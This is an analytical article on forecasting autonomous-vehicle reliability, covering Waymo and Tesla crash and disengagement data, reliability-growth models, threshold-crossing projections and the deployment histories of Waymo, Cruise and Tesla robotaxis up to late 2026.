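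IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%, which is reassuring because the two teams handled the data differently. But for all reportable crashes, IIHS found only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Gaps in the human data may partly explain the San Francisco result. Waymo (2025) pointed out in notes to its published crash data that California police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer. That can't be the whole explanation, because IIHS found 71% fewer crashes in Los Angeles, which is also in California.

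Insurance claims are another kind of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies comparing other people's claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims over 3.8 million miles in one study. In the other, which covered 25 million miles, it reports 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Those reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with human drivers of newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021), which have better safety equipment.

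Waymo said the first result showed that injury claims had been "completely eliminated". By the rule of three, however, zero claims in 3.8 million miles is compatible with a rate of up to 0.79 per million miles, and the longer study found a 92% reduction. Claims data have the advantage of not depending on police reports, and they take responsibility into account, which the crash comparison does not.

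### What critics dispute

Critics make three main objections, according to Quartz's summary of a Los Angeles Times report: Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, there have been too few severe crashes to support firm conclusions, and most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners.

Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, so operating on mapped roads doesn't give it an unfair advantage, but its record doesn't show how safe the cars would be in snow or on rural roads or freeways. The small number of severe crashes makes conclusions about deaths less certain than conclusions about serious injuries, where the difference is large enough to detect. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat its analysis. IIHS has done its own analysis, but it relied on crashes and miles that Waymo had reported. Companies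 don't have to disclose their mileage, and Waymo's competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there may be nobody inside to hurt. Waymo largely answers this by pointing out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down 82%.

A harder problem is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right comparison for judging its effect on road safety, and that no one has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. Both points are fair, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want the stricter comparison with sober, attentive drivers. The record also leaves out stalls, unless another vehicle hits the stalled car.

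### What the record says about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths because, it says, its fleet has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. Its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in its data were fatal. The total number of fatal crashes involving its cars could be higher, because the category excludes crashes on freeways, crashes outside the five areas and crashes for which Waymo has not obtained a police report, and the data stop at June. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) reports that in August an SUV in Dallas, which is outside those areas, struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, and he died.

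At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on its rate is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. If one person died, the bound is 1.75, and if three did, it is 2.86. The data therefore cannot show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers, although they don't suggest that the cars kill more. At over 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed RAND's 275 million miles within days of the end of June, but that distance would be enough evidence only if nobody had died.

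The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads and changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it was 1.12 in 2015, according to RAND testimony.

Waymo's researchers gathered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler in simulation and putting their system in the place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results could support a Bayesian prior. However, the reconstructions test whether the system avoids mistakes that people make, but it might also cause deaths through mistakes of its own.

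### Minor failures as early evidence

A forecaster can measure the rate of common failures much sooner than the rate of rare ones. The relative error of a failure rate is about 1.96/√*x*, where *x* is the number of failures, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires 96 failures. At its current rates, Waymo would have 96 injury crashes in about 143 million miles, but it would take 8.7 billion miles to have 96 serious ones.

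If the ratio of severe to minor failures is steady, a forecaster can estimate the severe rate by multiplying the minor rate by that ratio. Waymo's data provide a test. Its human benchmarks imply about 18 injury crashes for each serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious crashes, but there were three. If ten were the true expected number, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be less than 1%. A forecaster who had used the human ratio early on would have correctly expected far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but would have overestimated the number by a factor of about three.

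The ratio probably differs because Waymo has a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions, which tend to be less severe, make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, compared with about one in six for human drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. In this case the error overstated the risk, but in others it could understate it. A car that almost never scrapes a kerb could still fail to recognise a pedestrian lying in the road, because the two failures have different causes.

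The inference also fails when engineers reduce one kind of failure by increasing another. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will crash less and stall more, so stalls may rise as safety improves. The inference also fails if the trial avoids the conditions in which severe failures happen. Millions of miles at 25 miles an hour provide little evidence about deaths on freeways. The forecaster should therefore consider the causes of minor failures as well as their number, and replace a borrowed ratio with the system's own as soon as the system has had a few severe failures.

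### Why California's takeover counts mislead

Most operators keep their driverless mileage private. One way to compare them is by disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the automation during testing. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its roads to report these each year, and they happen often enough to give precise figures. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's testing and estimated that, by the end of that period, the median distance to the next one was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

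Disengagement figures are precise, but they don't measure how reliable the cars are. Suppose two companies test identical cars. One uses quiet suburban streets and tells its drivers to step in only to prevent a crash. The other tests in a city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure. The second company could easily report ten times as many disengagements per mile, even though its testing is more cautious and probably teaches it more.

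Even a single company's disengagement trend can mislead. As a car improves, its safety drivers may come to trust it and pay less attention. Disengagements would then fall both because the car needs less help and because drivers miss moments when they should take over. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat disengagements as a measure of safety, partly because doing so rewards companies for reducing the count instead of the risk. They still consider the trend useful for planning tests.

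A company can learn more from each disengagement by working out afterwards what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Kalra and Paddock describe developers doing this to check whether the car would have crashed. Disengagements that would have ended in a crash are the failures that matter when deciding whether to remove the driver, while the rest may show only that the driver was careful.

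## Projecting the date of crossing

Once a forecaster has set a threshold and measured current reliability, the date of crossing depends on how fast the system improves. If its mean exposure between failures doubles *g* times a year, then

years to crossing = log₂(required exposure between failures / current exposure between failures) / *g*

Suppose a car averages 500 miles between failures and must reach 50,000. That is a hundredfold improvement, or about 6.6 doublings. Getting there takes about 11 years if reliability doubles 0.6 times a year, 5.5 years at 1.2 doublings a year and 3.3 years at 2.

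If the true threshold is 100,000 miles, the car needs one more doubling, which adds 1.7 years at the slowest of these rates and six months at the fastest. Overestimating the current figure by a factor of two has the same effect. An error in *g* matters more, because halving *g* doubles the whole wait.

### Two models of reliability growth

Engineers who test machines expect failures to become rarer as testing accumulates, because each failure exposes a fault they can fix. The Duane model describes this with a power law. After *n* units of exposure, the expected number of failures so far is

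*N*(*n*) = *a n*^*b*

and the current failure rate is *ab n*^(−*β*), where *β* = 1 − *b* is the growth slope. Doubling the accumulated exposure multiplies the mean exposure between failures by 2^*β*. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for *β*. The Crow-AMSAA model, which Larry Crow developed at a US Army research agency, treats the same curve as a Poisson process with a changing rate, so that a forecaster can calculate confidence intervals.

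To fit the power law, the forecaster needs the total exposure *T* and the exposure *t*ᵢ at which each of the *r* failures occurred. The estimate of *b* is (*r* − 1) / Σ ln(*T*/*t*ᵢ). In NIST's example, ten failures in 1,500 hours give a slope of 0.52 and a mean of 310 hours between failures at the end of the test. The 80% confidence interval for that mean runs from 158 to 549 hours, so even the starting point of a projection can be uncertain by almost a factor of two in either direction.

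The power law implies that later improvements take much more testing than earlier ones. With a slope of 0.5, a hundredfold improvement takes 10,000 times as much accumulated testing.

The formula at the start of this section instead assumes exponential improvement in calendar time:

*λ*(*t*) = *λ*₀ e^(−*kt*), with *g* = *k* / ln 2

This model needs less detail, only dated failure counts and exposure for each month or software version. The two models agree when exposure grows exponentially. If accumulated miles double *d* times a year, the power law gives *g* = *βd*. With a slope *β* of 0.5, a fleet that doubles its total miles every year doubles its reliability every two years, but its progress slows when the fleet stops growing.

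Both models assume that improvement continues, but often it doesn't. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, by Jones at NASA, examines 14 sets of failure data, most of them from military handbooks. Four showed no reliability growth. In the other ten, the failure rate fell to an average of 17% of its starting value, and nearly all of them fitted a pattern of early decline followed by a constant rate. Jones calculates the starting rate from the first failure alone, so chance affects these percentages, but the flattening is clear in the largest set, which has 56 failures. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* fits a Duane curve with a slope of 0.28 to that set. Between the seventh and fiftieth failures, the fitted curve falls by 44%, while the actual cumulative failure rate fell by only 8%.

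A forecaster can check a model against the system's past data. Zhao and colleagues did this with Waymo's disengagements, using software that fits eight growth models. The models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each one for its past errors brought the predictions much closer together. Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing a model by its past accuracy on the same system, because the apparent plausibility of a model's assumptions has proved a poor guide.

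### How fast self-driving systems have improved

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted the exponential model to California disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. Cruise and Pony AI, two other robotaxi developers, clearly improved. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson process, and the trend was indistinguishable from zero after correcting for this. Waymo still had the fewest disengagements per mile of the four companies in the data, and it opened its driverless service in Chandler in 2020. A system near the threshold can therefore cross it with little recent improvement in its disengagement rate.

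Two annual figures would have suggested a much steeper trend than the two-year fit, which gives about 0.4 doublings a year. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) cites Waymo's statement that its miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000 in a year, almost one doubling.

The best-known estimate for Tesla comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* put the improvement in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the owner must supervise, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR took the mean distance between disengagements for each software version, dropped versions with few miles, and weighted city and highway driving equally. It converted miles to hours by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then multiplied by ln 2 to get the time a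 car has a 50% chance of driving without a failure, which is 6.9 hours if the failure rate is constant and the mean time between failures is ten hours. These conversions put driving on the same scale as other AI tasks and have little effect on the doubling time.

The data come from Tesla owners who volunteer to log problems on the FSD Community Tracker, which classes a disengagement as critical if it involved safety, such as avoiding an accident or running a red light. METR notes that these owners may use the system mainly where they know it works well. The samples are also small. In mid-2024, Electrek reported that the best figures, for version 12.3.6, were based on 24,000 miles, when Tesla claimed 1.6 billion miles for the whole fleet. That version went 181 miles between critical disengagements but only 28 between disengagements of any kind. Tesla doesn't publish its own count. METR considered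 it a bigger problem that Waymo, probably far ahead of Tesla, doesn't publish the data needed for the same calculation.

Newer data suggest faster progress. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog's analysis of the tracker's data up to June 2026, finds that miles per critical disengagement rose from 128 for an early version to 1,950 for version 14. Its fit, which gives the most recent versions the most weight, puts the doubling time at 0.97 years.

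But figures for a new release are unreliable. Version 14.1 appeared to average about 9,300 miles, about 20 times its predecessor's figure, but the average then fell to about 1,600 with version 14.2. The blog attributes the spike to the small number of drives that early testers had logged. Electrek reported a smaller drop for version 13, whose highway figure fell from 723 to 624 miles as the sample nearly doubled. It also reported that version 13's overall gain over version 12.5 was about 2.7-fold, whereas Tesla had promised five- to sixfold.

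| System | Data | Doublings a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | California, 2017–2019, from Pan and colleagues | 0.4 (−0.2 to 0.9) |
| Cruise | Same | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7) |
| Pony AI | Same | 2.5 (1.1 to 4.0) |
| Zoox | Same | −0.1 (−0.9 to 0.6) |
| Tesla FSD | Tracker, to 2025, from METR | 0.6 |
| Tesla FSD | Tracker, to June 2026, from *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* | 1.0 |

The Tesla record also provides a rough test of the power law. The fleet's total went from 1.6 billion miles in mid-2024 to 10 billion in spring 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). That is 2.6 doublings of exposure, which at typical slopes should yield between 0.8 and 1.6 doublings of reliability. The tracker shows about 3.4 doublings, from 181 miles to 1,950. If the tracker is roughly right, accumulated miles explain less than half of the improvement, and a forecast based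 only on them would have been too pessimistic. The rest of the improvement presumably came from new software, hardware and training methods.

### Does each nine take the same work?

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI side of Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Dolgov's rule of thumb is that each nine takes ten times as much work as the last. A team of constant size that reaches 90% in its first year would reach five nines (99.999%) after five years under Karpathy's rule and after about 11,000 years under Dolgov's. Dolgov's rule fits steady exponential progress only if the team's resources or productivity grow tenfold with each nine.

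Nobody publishes how much work each nine took, so outsiders can test only whether each nine takes about the same time, which is what matters for dates. One nine is 3.3 doublings. Karpathy estimated, with some hesitation, that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, which would be 1.3 to 2 doublings a year. The tracker shows a less even pace. Miles per critical disengagement rose from 128 in 2022 to 395 for version 13.2.9, which Tesla released in May 2025 according to Fortune (2025). That is a rate of about six years per nine. The figure then rose to 1,950 in 13 months, a rate of about 19 months per nine.

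So nines did not arrive at regular intervals. If Tesla put more work into the last year, Karpathy could still be right that each nine takes the same amount of work. His rule is a reasonable starting assumption for a project with steady resources, but it doesn't justify projecting one year's pace over a decade.

### From a date to a probability distribution

*The Tracker Shows a Collapse* projects that Tesla's fleet will reach 48,000 miles per critical disengagement around 2031, with a 90% range of 2030 to 2033. The blog derives this target from its claim that Waymo removed its safety drivers at roughly 30,000 city miles between disengagements. The target matches the cost threshold in the earlier worked example only by coincidence.

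The range is too narrow. The blog's 90% interval for reliability in 2032 spans about a factor of 100, which is nearly seven years of progress at one doubling a year. The blog's code also dates version 13.2.9 to mid-2024, about a year too early. With the date corrected, the recent pace is about 2.1 doublings a year, twice the fitted rate.

The target is also open to dispute. Electrek reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who heads FSD at Tesla, has said unsupervised driving requires about 700,000 miles per critical intervention, to match the distance human drivers cover between collisions. The table shows how many years from mid-2026 it would take to reach each target, starting from 1,950 miles.

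| Required miles | At 0.6 doublings a year | At 1.0 | At 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 7.7 years | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 700,000 | 14.1 years | 8.5 years | 4.0 years |

The projected dates for the average privately owned Tesla across North America run from 2028 to 2040, but a company can start much sooner in an easier domain. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis, which run a modified version of FSD.

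To turn such a spread into probabilities, the forecaster gives each input a range, draws a random value from each, calculates the years to crossing, and repeats this several thousand times. For the car that must go from 500 miles to 50,000, suppose the growth rate has a median of 1.2 doublings a year and an 80% chance of lying between 0.6 and 2.4, which covers most of the measured rates above, and the required improvement has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of the estimate. If both inputs follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the median wait is 5.5 years and the 80% range is 2.7 to 11.4 years. Knowing the required improvement exactly would shrink that range only to 2.8 to 11.1 years, so here a better estimate of the growth rate would narrow the forecast far more than a better estimate of the threshold.

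This still assumes that the trend continues. The right-hand column adds a 20% chance that it stalls short of the threshold.

| | If the trend continues | With a 20% chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing within 3 years | 14% | 11% |
| Crossing within 5 years | 43% | 34% |
| Crossing within 10 years | 85% | 68% |
| Median wait | 5.5 years | 6.6 years |

With a 20% chance of a stall, the forecaster can't name any date by which crossing is 90% likely. The 20% is a judgement and may be too low. Two of the four companies in the California data had no measurable trend, and most of the machines that Jones studied stopped improving.

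### What breaks the trend

A new architecture can cause a jump that looks like a faster trend. In autumn 2024, Tesla replaced hand-written rules for highway driving with a neural network. An apparently exponential gain looked much more linear when Fortune (2025) counted only versions released after the switch. According to ReliaSoft's software manual, *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, the model is meant for tracking reliability within one phase of testing, not across phases. It is safer to fit each architecture separately and treat the next one as an uncertain event that could raise or lower reliability. The share of FSD drives with no disengagement fell from 83% in version 14.2 to 65% in version 14.3, which the blog attributes mainly to one build with a rewritten compiler.

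That fall also depends on what counts as a failure, because miles per critical disengagement rose slightly between the same two versions. Tesla's own measure counts major collisions. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported one per 5.1 million supervised miles in November 2025, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gave 5.3 million the following February. The figure barely moved, partly because it pools billions of miles from several versions. A forecaster who switched measures partway through would create a false trend or hide a real one.

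When a system's operating domain widens, its average reliability can fall even if it improves everywhere. Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, notes that city driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in the company's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If a car averages 1,000 miles between failures in cities and 5,000 on highways, that shift alone lowers the overall average from about 2,050 miles to 1,870. The effect is modest, and it can't explain why crashes with airbag deployments rose by 160% on highways as well, which Motorhead says outpaced the growth in miles driven.

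Larger reversals happen too. Consumer Watchdog reported, using California data, that the self-driving company Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. With 103 disengagements in 2024 and 244 in 2025, the drop is too large to be due to chance, but it could reflect harder test routes or more cautious safety drivers.

The most serious difficulty is that the supervising driver prevents some collisions. FSD has about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major collision, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many of them would have become collisions if the owner had not stepped in. The unsupervised collision rate could be between roughly one per 1,950 miles and one per 5.3 million miles, a gap of more than 11 doublings. If the share of disengagements that would have ended in a collision stays constant, the data can still be used to estimate how fast reliability is improving,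 but not its current level. At one doubling a year, that uncertainty alone could move the projected date by up to 11 years.

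## What happened to robotaxi operators

Several companies have taken the safety driver out of their robotaxis, and their experience since then is better evidence about scaling than any supervised trial. Waymo grew slowly for years and then very fast. Cruise collapsed within months of getting full approval in San Francisco. Tesla began to grow only in the second half of 2026, and Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan for four months.

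### Waymo's slow start

Google's project began in 2009 as a copilot that drove the car while a person stood by to take over. *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the company concluded this arrangement was unsafe. In 2015 it started building its own two-seat car with no pedals or steering wheel, and in 2017 it went back to modifying cars already on sale.

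Kothari recounts in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's first 10 million autonomous miles took ten years and the next 10 million took one. Nearly all of those miles must have had a safety driver aboard, because Waymo did not pass one million rider-only miles until January 2023, more than two years after it opened its driverless service in Chandler in 2020. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) equates that distance to 80 years of driving by an average American.

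Forty-one months later the total was 271.3 million miles, having doubled about every five months. Waymo drove 50.7 million of those miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

Waymo removed supervisors one area at a time. In August 2023 California regulators fully approved driverless taxi services in San Francisco for both Waymo and Cruise (Our World in Data, *Track driverless taxi usage in California*). By May 2024 Waymo also served Phoenix and part of Los Angeles. In May 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission let it extend service down the peninsula from San Francisco to San José. Waymo had applied on 26 March, and nobody protested (CPUC, 2025). Outside California, Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta, and then in four more cities on one day in early 2026. It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, which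 brought the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

### The jump in 2024

California requires robotaxi companies to report their trips every quarter, and these reports are the best public record of growth. The figures below through December 2024 come from *Visualizing Waymo’s Rise In Ridership*. Later figures come from CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025), Donnelly's *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* (2025) and Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

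| Month | Waymo trips in California | Multiple of the same month a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 38,473 | |
| December 2023 | 72,595 | |
| May 2024 | 143,621 | |
| September 2024 | 354,124 | 9.2 |
| December 2024 | 541,378 | 7.5 |
| May 2025 | 876,000 | 6.1 |
| September 2025 | about 1.0 million | 2.8 |
| September 2026 | 1,528,823 | 1.5 |

Growth in 2024 was uneven. Trips rose by only 27% between December 2023 and April 2024, then almost sixfold by December 2024. Using the same state data, Abdelhalim (2026) found in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* that growth reached as high as 50% a month in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and ended its waiting list in San Francisco.

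This jump did not require a sudden gain in reliability, because Waymo had already removed the drivers. The company had been rationing rides and then stopped. That spring, one of its managers told Meyer that "it's bad business to overrun supply". A forecaster tracking only failure rates would have noticed nothing unusual in May 2024, but knowing the length of the waiting list might have led them to expect a surge when it ended.

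The growth continued despite bad safety news at the time. Waymo had recently recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. Federal regulators had just opened an investigation into 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions with stationary objects such as gates and parked cars.

The same manager said the system could handle dozens more cities "tomorrow". Waymo took more than two years to go from three cities to 14, so either the claim was optimistic or something other than the driving software, such as permits or the supply of vehicles, limited how fast it expanded.

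### National rides and fleet size

Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and about half a million by March 2026. TechYes still put the figure at about 500,000 in May. Weekly rides nationwide grew fivefold in the first 11 months and doubled in the next 11, a slowdown much like California's.

Waymo's fleet grew from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to over 2,000 that August, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Fleet Jumps in California as Tesla Extends Austin Robotaxi Service*. It had nearly 4,000 cars by June 2026. In October it still had roughly 4,000, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

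Dividing Waymo's rides by its cars gives about 24 rides per car per day in spring 2025 and about 18 a year later. Some of the fall may come from how the cars were counted, since the June car count comes from a recall and may include cars that weren't carrying passengers. But rides per car would also fall if Waymo added cars faster than customers.

Most of the cars are still in the oldest markets. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a city-by-city breakdown from Bloomberg with at least 3,800 cars in total. The Bay Area had more than 1,200 of them, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, which together make up about two thirds of the fleet. Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had only dozens each. (Herger's guess of 4 million rides a month nationally is probably too high. It scales up a figure of 1.4 million for the Bay Area alone, but that is about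 what Waymo reported for all of California.)

### The freeway pause

On 21 May 2026, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in the United States. It had been offering freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). The company said it needed to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software" (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*).

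Waymo pulled its robotaxis off freeways because some had driven into construction zones. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area during April and May. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to the federal filing quoted in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In the Bay Area, some cars entered active construction lanes because the software prioritised avoiding other hazards, and others did not recognise the zone. The recall was the fleet's sixth. The previous one, in May, came after cars drove into flooded roads, and that month Waymo also paused service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Dallas and Houston because of flooding or severe weather.

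When Waymo's software failed on certain roads, the company removed those roads from its operating domain and kept running the rest of the service without safety drivers. For a forecaster, this is a mild setback, because Waymo kept most of its customers while it worked on the fault.

Waymo still lost some rides. Its weekly trips in California fell from 330,400 in April to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August. It began gradually restoring freeway access at the end of July, and weekly trips rose to 357,000 in September. The average trip with a passenger lengthened from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third. Hubbard had set a rebound in trips and a recovery in their length as tests of whether the freeway pause explained the dip, and both results supported that explanation.

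Growth had slowed before the pause began, so the pause can't explain all of the slowdown. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data* shows 3.9 million trip requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, of which Waymo fulfilled 95.5%, or about 283,000 rides a week. April's figure, about five months later, was 17% higher, which is equivalent to growing 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold in a year. So while the freeways were open, Waymo was already growing at roughly the rate it would record for the year to September.

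### Empty miles

California's reports divide a robotaxi's driving into waiting or repositioning, going to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim added up the miles in each category from August 2023 to December 2025, covering 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had a passenger aboard for only 53.6% of that distance.

The share had started at 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. Other measures kept improving. Empty driving per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8, and the wait between passengers fell to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with an average of 28.6 over the whole period. Abdelhalim suggests that a larger fleet and more riders let Waymo spread its cars more evenly, so each had a shorter drive to a pick-up. The miles cars drove while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. Earlier research put empty driving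 at over 40% for Uber and Lyft as well.

In the third quarter of 2026, the share of miles driven empty rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the second quarter, but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard's figures imply that about 85% of the extra miles were empty, and that empty miles per ride rose from about 2.8 to 3.9. That undid roughly half of the improvement since 2023.

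Hubbard offers several possible causes, but the published data aren't enough to distinguish between them. The fleet may have outgrown demand, Waymo may have been sending cars to prepare new territory, or the partial return of freeway service may have left cars in the wrong places.

A robotaxi operator can tolerate more empty driving than a human driver can, because there is no driver to pay. But miles can be a misleading measure of growth. In California, driverless miles grew at a healthy rate between the second and third quarters even though the number of rides fell. Rides are the better measure of deployment, but miles are still the right measure of exposure for calculating crash rates.

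### Is Waymo running out of customers?

The slowdown could mean that Waymo has already reached most of the people in its service areas who want rides at its prices. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Monthly trips in California rose by about 650,000 in the year to September 2025 but only about 520,000 in the year after, so growth slowed in absolute terms as well as proportionally. Rides per car fell and empty miles rose. Waymo also fulfilled 95% to 96% of requests throughout 2025, which suggests it wasn't turning many people away, although high prices and long waits can deter people from making a request.

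Waymo still has a lot of room to grow in California. Uber and Lyft together carry 300 to 320 million passenger trips a year in the state, according to Donnelly, and Waymo's September total was about 6% of their monthly average. Their figure includes many places where Waymo doesn't operate, so Waymo's share in central San Francisco must be much higher.

The other explanation is that temporary limits held Waymo back. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that the state commission's delay in deciding Waymo's application was keeping the company out of parts of Northern and Southern California. The delay also prevented Waymo from charging for rides in its new vehicle, the Ojai, which had begun carrying passengers in June. The commission decided the application in a letter of 14 August (CPUC, 2026), and the approved area covers 18 counties, including Sacramento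 and San Diego.

The two explanations may both be right. Waymo's filings listed the same 1,796 census tracts, in five counties, in the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The number rose to 6,298 only in the filing for the third quarter of 2026. A service confined to a fixed area will eventually reach most of the willing customers there. If growth slowed because Waymo had saturated the old area, the new permit should ease the slowdown.

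September's figures alone can't show whether the limits on Waymo's growth were mainly temporary or came from weak demand. Trips were 50% higher than a year earlier but only 8% above April's weekly peak, and the freeways closed and reopened in the five months between. The larger area in the filing shows where Waymo may operate but doesn't prove that it gave rides there. If trips in the following quarters grow much faster than 1.5-fold a year as new counties open, the limits were mainly temporary. If the cars spread out and total trips barely rise, Waymo has a demand problem that more reliable driving won't do much to fix.

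### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, won the same approval as Waymo in August 2023. That October, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit and dragged her. Regulators made Cruise suspend driverless operations in San Francisco, and the company soon halted them nationwide. By May 2024 it was again testing in Arizona with safety drivers, but General Motors wound down the business late that year.

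In California's disengagement data for 2017 to 2019, Cruise improved at about 1.2 doublings a year, three times Waymo's estimated rate. A forecaster who ranked the companies by that trend would have wrongly expected Cruise to catch up.

Cruise had met the regulator's threshold but lost its permission after one crash. In the earlier worked example, a suspension like this can make up most of the cost of a failure. Waymo was hardly affected. Its California trips were flat at about 57,000 a month in October and November 2023, then rose by more than a quarter in December.

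Two other American programmes ended earlier in their development. Uber gave up self-driving cars in 2020, two years after one of its vehicles killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Apple closed its project in February 2024, having never tested on public roads without safety drivers. Amazon's Zoox still carries passengers in San Francisco, but Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* explains that its pilot permit bars it from charging them. Of these five well-funded programmes, counting Waymo, three had closed by the end of 2024. That record makes the 20% chance of a stall in the previous section's example look low, even though the three closed for different reasons.

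### Tesla

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each supervised by an employee on board. On 22 January 2026 it began offering rides without a monitor in Austin, in what its head of AI called "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The number stayed small for months. A reader commenting on CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) put it at 38 of 64 cars in May. That is a weak source, but other evidence also points to a small fleet.

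Tesla told investors that its unsupervised cars had driven just over 380,000 miles by 22 July with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one such incident every 127,000 miles, so it couldn't show that the cars matched human drivers, who have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles in Waymo's areas. Tesla must have relied on other evidence, such as its supervised driving, or accepted the uncertainty.

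Growth then accelerated. The service was running without supervision in Austin, Dallas and Houston, and added Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to EVwire. Over two weeks in August, volunteers logged 170 rides in 54 cars in Austin, none with a monitor aboard. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reported this alongside a passenger's film of one car driving through a line of plastic bollards.

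Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). That implies an average of about 100,000 miles a week between late July and the announcement. In the week ending 18 October, the fleet drove 558,000 miles, more than five times that average.

Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin that week, compared with a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, then said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that Waymo's figure was an average for April to June, and that Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla nationally.

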